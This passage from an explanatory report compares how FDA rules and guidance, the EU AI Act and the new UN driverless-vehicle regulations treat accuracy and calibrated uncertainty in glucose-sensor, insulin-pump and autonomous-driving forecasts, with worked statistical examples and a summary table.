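Using the confidence bound makes a sensor less likely to pass by chance. Suppose 870 of 1,000 independent readings below 70 mg/dL are within 15 mg/dL of the laboratory value. The observed share is 87% and the lower bound is 85.1%, so the sensor passes. If 87 of 100 readings were that accurate, the observed share would be the same, but the lower bound would be only about 80% and the sensor would fail.

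Repeated readings from the same person provide less information than independent ones. If the 1,000 readings came from 100 people, and results from the same person had a correlation of 0.3, they would provide as much information as about 270 independent readings. The lower bound would then be below 84%, and the sensor would fail.

#### Why the rule does not bound the next forecast

The 95% in the sensor rule is the confidence level for the study's result, not the probability that a particular reading is accurate. If a sensor that barely passes reads 65 mg/dL, the patient's actual glucose may be between 50 and 80 only about 85% of the time. At a reading of 100, an error of up to 15% puts actual glucose between 87 and 118, and the rule requires that accuracy for only about 70% of readings.

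These figures work like Wilks's tolerance limits with a width fixed in advance. They average over many patients and situations, so a pump can't use them to tell which readings are bad.

The limits also apply to current glucose, whereas the pump acts on a forecast. Suppose sensor errors have a standard deviation of 10 mg/dL, and the model's errors in predicting the next hour's change have a standard deviation of 20 mg/dL. If the two are independent, the total error has a standard deviation of 22.4 mg/dL, and the 95% lower bound is 37 mg/dL below the forecast. Even with a perfect sensor, it would be 33 mg/dL below.

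Two other limits concern the direction of change, which matters more for forecasting. No more than 1% of readings may show glucose rising by more than 1 mg/dL per minute when it is actually falling by more than 2, and the same limit applies to the opposite error. If a pump extended the false rise for 30 minutes while glucose kept falling, its forecast would be at least 90 mg/dL too high.

FDA also allows no sensor readings above 180 mg/dL when actual glucose is below 70. That error could lead a pump to give insulin during hypoglycemia. But by the rule of three, a study that finds no such errors in 5,000 independent high readings is still compatible with a rate as high as 0.06%. A patient whose sensor reads above 180 for a quarter of the day gets about 26,000 high readings a year, and at that rate, about 16 of them would be wrong in this way.

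The rule suits a pump well because it groups errors by the sensor reading, which is available to the pump, instead of by actual glucose, which isn't. The label must also report accuracy by actual glucose, in five ranges from below 54 to above 250 mg/dL, with separate results for each intended population and each body site where people wear the sensor. The manufacturer must show consistent accuracy throughout the wear period, and similar accuracy in children unless it can justify leaving out pediatric data.

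### The rule for the dosing algorithm

FDA's *Classification of the Interoperable Automated Glycemic Controller* (2022) added section 862.1356, which covers the algorithm that calculates doses and sends commands to the pump. Tandem had requested the classification in 2019 for its Control-IQ system. Like the sensor rule, the section sets binding conditions that a device must meet to stay out of the highest risk class.

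Unlike the sensor rule, the algorithm rule contains no numerical limits on performance. The manufacturer must provide clinical data that represent the intended users and relevant situations, and the FDA decides whether the performance is appropriate. The rule doesn't mention forecasts or their uncertainty, so an algorithm that makes no forecast could qualify.

Several conditions address the kinds of failure that call for a fallback:

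- The algorithm may take glucose readings only from sensors cleared under section 862.1355, unless the FDA accepts another type.
- It must keep operating safely when it receives data outside the specified limits.
- Treatment must stay safe when the algorithm loses contact with the sensor or pump.
- The device must keep a record of commands, alarms, malfunctions and lost connections.

These conditions would help with a missing signal or an impossible value, but would not catch a wrong forecast based on plausible readings from a working sensor.

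Clinical data may reveal the effects of a pump's forecasts, because a study tests the whole system. If a pump has a poor model but a very cautious dosing rule, its patients may still do well. This is a good reason to judge results instead of forecasts, but it tells the regulator little about how much of the safety comes from the model and how much from the dosing rule. A later update that made the dosing less cautious could expose the model's weakness.

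Such studies are also too small to measure rare harms. If 100 people used a pump for six months without severe hypoglycemia, the true rate could still be as high as six events per 100 patients per year. FDA can require the manufacturer to collect data after the device goes on sale to confirm that it is safe in ordinary use and watch for rare events. The label must report how often severe hypoglycemia and ketoacidosis occurred in the clinical study.

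### FDA guidance on closed-loop devices

FDA's *Technical Considerations for Medical Devices with Physiologic Closed-Loop Control Technology* (2023) contains more detailed advice on devices that measure something in the body and adjust treatment automatically. The document is final but nonbinding. It covers automated insulin delivery, ventilators, anesthesia machines and other equipment.

The FDA recommends that manufacturers measure how much the response to treatment varies between patients and within one patient over time. It also recommends that they quantify the sensor's uncertainty across its range and account for delays and for disturbances such as meals. Manufacturers should then test the finished device under normal and foreseeable worst-case conditions, using a structured set of disturbances and uncertainties. This approach is closer to max-min planning than to calibration, because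 the FDA's advice on control algorithms doesn't include stating a probability for each forecast.

The correction dose from the insulin section shows how the two approaches differ. With glucose at 150 mg/dL and a margin of 40, the lower bound allowed 0.8 unit, assuming that one unit lowers glucose by 50. A stress test might assume that the sensor reads 20% too high, so actual glucose is 125, and that one unit lowers it by 70. Glucose would then fall to 69, just inside the hypoglycemic range, so the dose would fail the stress test even though it satisfies the 95% bound. But the designer can't tell from the stress test whether this combination occurs once in 20 doses or once in 10,000, and needs to know that to decide how much insulin to hold back.

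FDA suggests in its guidance that the tests can include every combination of adjustable settings. A device with five settings, each with ten possible values, has 100,000 combinations. That is far too many to try on patients, so most of this evidence has to come from simulation. FDA accepts bench, computer, animal and clinical tests, depending on the device and its risks.

The agency also recommends safeguards that don't depend on an accurate forecast. It advises designers to consider capping each dose and the total over time, counting any drug the body has not yet responded to (for an insulin pump, the insulin on board). It also advises them to plan fallback modes that give the user enough time to react, and to have the device warn the user when it approaches its safe operating limits.

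The guidance is not meant to give specific recommendations on machine learning. Manufacturers whose control algorithms use machine learning should describe the model and its training, show that the data represent the intended patients, and discuss the design and test plan with the FDA in advance. A company using a neural network like the one in Liu and colleagues' safety filter would therefore have general advice on testing the pump but no published target for the network's bounds.

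### The FDA's draft on AI-enabled devices

FDA's *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025) addresses that gap more directly. The agency published this draft on January 7, 2025. It describes what manufacturers should submit for any medical device that uses AI, and it recommends information about uncertainty in several places:

- For performance testing, the draft calls information on the uncertainty of device outputs important because it helps reviewers interpret them. It suggests studies of repeatability and reproducibility as one way to quantify this uncertainty.
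- In describing how they developed the model, manufacturers should explain any calibration of its output.
- Software that predicts how a patient's illness will develop may need a calibration analysis, among other methods.
- The public summary should describe the "statistical confidence level of predictions" and other measures of uncertainty, where applicable.

None of these recommendations sets a coverage level or clearly calls for a prediction interval. Repeatability is a different property from calibration. A model that forecasts 120 mg/dL every time it is given the same data is perfectly repeatable, but if glucose always ends at 80 mg/dL, the forecast is always 40 mg/dL too high.

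The recommendation for the public summary is also ambiguous. A manufacturer could meet it by reporting a confidence interval for the model's average error, which would not show patients how far off a single forecast might be. The final version could explicitly recommend reporting coverage.

The draft gives stronger guidance on how to run a trustworthy test. It says manufacturers should fix the study plan and success criteria before they see the results, and keep the test data away from the people who develop the model. The test data should generally come from different sites than the development data, and the draft gives at least three geographically diverse US sites as an example. Confidence intervals should account for repeated measurements on the same patient. These practices would also improve a coverage test.

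FDA also warns about software that rejects poor-quality inputs, which is a form of abstaining. The rejected cases may be the hard ones, and leaving them out makes the device look better than it is. In the draft, FDA suggests repeating the analysis with every rejected case counted as a failure. If a device answers 900 of 1,000 cases and gets 95% of those right, its worst-case accuracy is 85.5%. The same check should apply to a pump that stops forecasting whenever its prediction interval gets too wide, because the patient may most need help then.

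The draft recommends analyzing subgroups defined by factors such as sex, age, race, disease characteristics, site and equipment. A subgroup needs enough patients for a statistically conclusive result only if the manufacturer makes a specific claim about it. This is reasonable for a small study with many subgroups, but a manufacturer could follow the advice and still have a very uncertain estimate of coverage for children or for patients with kidney disease.

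The FDA has taken a long time to finalize the draft. On October 1, 2026, it listed the draft among its top priorities for completion in fiscal 2027 (Taylor, 2026, *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*). The agency took comments on the list until November 30. Even a final version would be guidance, so it would not make these recommendations legally binding.

### Accuracy duties in the EU AI Act

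The EU AI Act of 2024, which is binding law, treats AI in a medical device as high-risk if the AI is the device itself or a safety component of it and an independent body must assess the device before sale. Article 15 requires high-risk systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness throughout their life. Manufacturers must include the accuracy levels and metrics in the instructions. They may use backup and fail-safe plans to make a system robust.

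Article 15 does not require prediction intervals or set a coverage level. A manufacturer could report a pump's typical forecast error, the coverage of its prediction intervals, or both. Typical error is the easier figure to produce, but it would not show how often glucose falls below the bound the pump acts on.

These duties were originally due to apply to medical devices from August 2, 2027. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing that date to August 2, 2028, at the latest. The duties do not apply yet under either date. Article 15 does not apply directly to cars that need EU approval, which come under separate vehicle legislation.

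### The UN rules for automated driving

Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that a forum of the UN Economic Commission for Europe adopted the first international rules for fully driverless systems on June 24, 2026. The rules establish common safety requirements and a shared method for validating these vehicles, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026).

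The rules come in two parallel texts. UN Regulation No. 185 is for countries that approve vehicles under a 1958 agreement and recognize each other's approvals. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 comes under a 1998 agreement that also includes the United States and China, and takes effect in a country only through that country's own law.

Neither text binds carmakers by itself yet. In a notice dated July 30, 2026, the United Nations (2026) gave the countries in the 1958 agreement six months to object to Regulation No. 185. If no more than one fifth of them object, the regulation will count as adopted and enter into force at the end of January 2027. A country that objects will not have to apply it.

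#### What the safety case must show

The main document a manufacturer must produce is a safety case. The law firm Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes this as a structured, evidence-based argument that the vehicle is safe enough to put on the market. It notes that the draft global regulation did not prescribe a single performance metric with a clear pass mark. Japan's representative, who co-chaired the drafting group, made a similar point in March 2026. He explained that the drafts rely more on the safety case, the company's safety management and monitoring in service, according to a session report on GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle rules.

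The required level of safety is at least that of a competent and careful human driver, with no unreasonable risk to passengers or other road users, as another law firm explains in Shoosmiths' *UN automated driving regulation*. The summary of the global regulation in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) lists the evidence that manufacturers must provide:

- A safety management system, which sets out how the company finds and controls risks.
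- Tests in simulation, on a track and on real roads.
- A safety case showing that the system can safely perform the entire driving task.
- Monitoring and reporting after the vehicles go into service.

A US notice in the Federal Register on the draft also lists requirements for safe interaction between the system and its users.

The summary doesn't list calibrated forecasts as a separate requirement, but a carmaker can still use them in its safety case. It might argue that its prediction regions contain every pedestrian throughout 99% of drives, that the car never hits anyone who stays inside them, and that a fallback prevents a collision in all but one in 10,000 of the remaining drives. The chance of hitting a pedestrian on any given drive would then be one in a million.

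This argument divides the problem into parts that the carmaker can test separately. Supporting the coverage claim with 95% confidence takes only 299 independent drives without a miss. The fallback claim is much harder to support. By the rule of three, it takes about 30,000 misses without a collision. At one miss in 100 drives, collecting them on the road would take three million drives, no fewer than testing the final figure directly. A simulator can create 30,000 misses on purpose, but the result is only as reliable as the simulated misses are realistic. The carmaker would also have to prove the remaining claim, that the car never hits anyone inside the regions.

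A different carmaker could make its case without assigning probabilities to individual forecasts, for example by keeping worst-case distances like Mobileye's and slowing down wherever it can't. It would instead have to justify the limits it assumes on how other road users behave. An approval authority will therefore have to judge very different kinds of argument against the same standard, the competent and careful driver. That standard is harder to measure than the error of a glucose sensor, and if the authority interprets it in terms of deaths, direct evidence requires hundreds of millions of miles of driving.

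The rules may become more specific. GlobalAutoRegs (2026) lists a guidance document, dated November 13, 2026, on the structure of the safety case and the evidence for each requirement. The drafting group has also asked for a mandate to prepare at least two rounds of amendments. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the first drafts should be ready by January 2028 and the final ones by January 2029. Either the guidance or the amendments could include advice on forecast uncertainty.

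At a meeting in January 2026, China's representative described a national regulation based on the global draft but with more detailed provisions, according to GlobalAutoRegs. The EU already has a binding approval rule for driverless vehicles, published on EUR-Lex. It combines performance requirements and tests with manufacturer documents demonstrating that the system is free of unreasonable safety risks in the relevant scenarios and throughout its life. The stated reason is that automated driving systems are too complex to assess with requirements and tests alone. The US standard for automatic emergency braking relies instead on set pass-or-fail tests.

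#### Voluntary standards for the safety case

Carmakers can use voluntary standards to organize their safety work. ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise when nothing has broken, such as a camera that misses a pedestrian in low sun or a forecast that puts the pedestrian in the wrong place. Under this standard, the manufacturer sets criteria for acceptable risk and checks that the remaining risk meets them. ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, covers the safety of AI in road vehicles, and UL 4600 covers safety cases for autonomous products. DIN SPEC 92005 deals with uncertainty but excludes the criteria for safety functions.

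### Should regulators require calibrated bounds?

The best argument for requiring coverage checks is that they can detect a problem long before injury counts can. Suppose 1,000 people use a pump that issues a 95% lower bound on glucose every five minutes. Even if each person's forecasts counted as only one independent case a day, a rise in the miss rate from 5% to 6% would be clear within about a week. If severe hypoglycemia occurred five times per 100 patients a year, the same group would have about one event in that week, too few to show a change.

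Requiring prediction intervals would prevent companies from presenting confidence in a model's average accuracy as confidence in its next forecast. It would also give regulators a common measure for comparing models that work in very different ways, including neural networks that nobody can fully explain.

The FDA's sensor rule could serve as a model for a rule on forecasts. For a pump's 95% lower glucose bounds, such a rule might require the lower 95% confidence bound on coverage to exceed 93%, with separate results for children, the hours after exercise and the time after a bolus. If true coverage were 95%, a study with about 1,200 independent forecasts in each group would have a 90% chance of passing. Researchers can run a study this large on recorded data without changing anyone's treatment.

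The main argument against requiring a coverage test is that a system can pass it and still be unsafe. A pump could set every lower bound at 40 mg/dL, pass easily, and then calculate doses without using the bounds. A limit on interval width would rule out such loose bounds, but it wouldn't ensure that the pump used them. The regulator would still have to test the complete system, and if that test is good enough, a separate test of the bounds may add cost without much benefit.

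Devices can also be conservative without calibrated bounds. The marketed pumps described earlier use fixed margins, and several have reduced hypoglycemia in randomized trials. A universal requirement for calibrated bounds could keep such devices off the market because their margins have no stated probability, even though they have better clinical evidence than any of the statistical methods. It would also conflict with the UN regulation's technology-neutral approach.

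A coverage figure may also create false confidence. It holds for the population and conditions tested, and several models in the previous section lost most of their coverage when these changed. A regulator would also have to choose which groups to test, and companies would have a reason to focus on those groups and neglect others.

These objections are strong against a rule for every device, but much weaker against one that applies only when a manufacturer relies on a stated probability to argue that its device is safe. That manufacturer should have to prove that the probability holds on independent data, for groups chosen in advance, and keep checking it after release. A company that uses fixed margins or worst-case limits would justify those in other ways. Both would still need evidence from the complete system, since a system with a good bound can still be unsafe if its dosing rule or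 planner uses the bound badly.

### How the texts compare

The table gives the position in early December 2026.

| Text | Legal force | Calibrated uncertainty for single forecasts | Evidence accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 CFR 862.1355, glucose sensors | Binding condition for the lower risk class | Omitted; the rule bounds the share of accurate readings | Clinical study against laboratory measurements |
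| 21 CFR 862.1356, dosing algorithms | Binding condition for the lower risk class | Omitted | Clinical data that the FDA considers appropriate, user studies and software tests |
| FDA guidance on closed-loop devices | Final, nonbinding | Not in the advice on control algorithms; recommends quantifying sensor uncertainty and testing worst cases | Bench, computer, animal and clinical tests |
| FDA draft on AI-enabled devices | Draft, nonbinding | Recommends describing uncertainty, and calibration analysis for some devices; sets no coverage level | Tests on independent data with criteria set in advance |
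| EU AI Act, Article 15 | Binding law, not yet applicable to medical devices | Omitted; requires stated accuracy levels and metrics | Technical documentation and an independent assessment |
| UN Regulation No. 185 | Open to objections until the end of January 2027 | No coverage level in published summaries; a safety case may include one | Safety case, safety management system, tests and monitoring |
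| Global Technical Regulation No. 26 | Takes effect through national law | Not listed as a separate requirement in the published summary | Safety case, safety management system, tests and monitoring |
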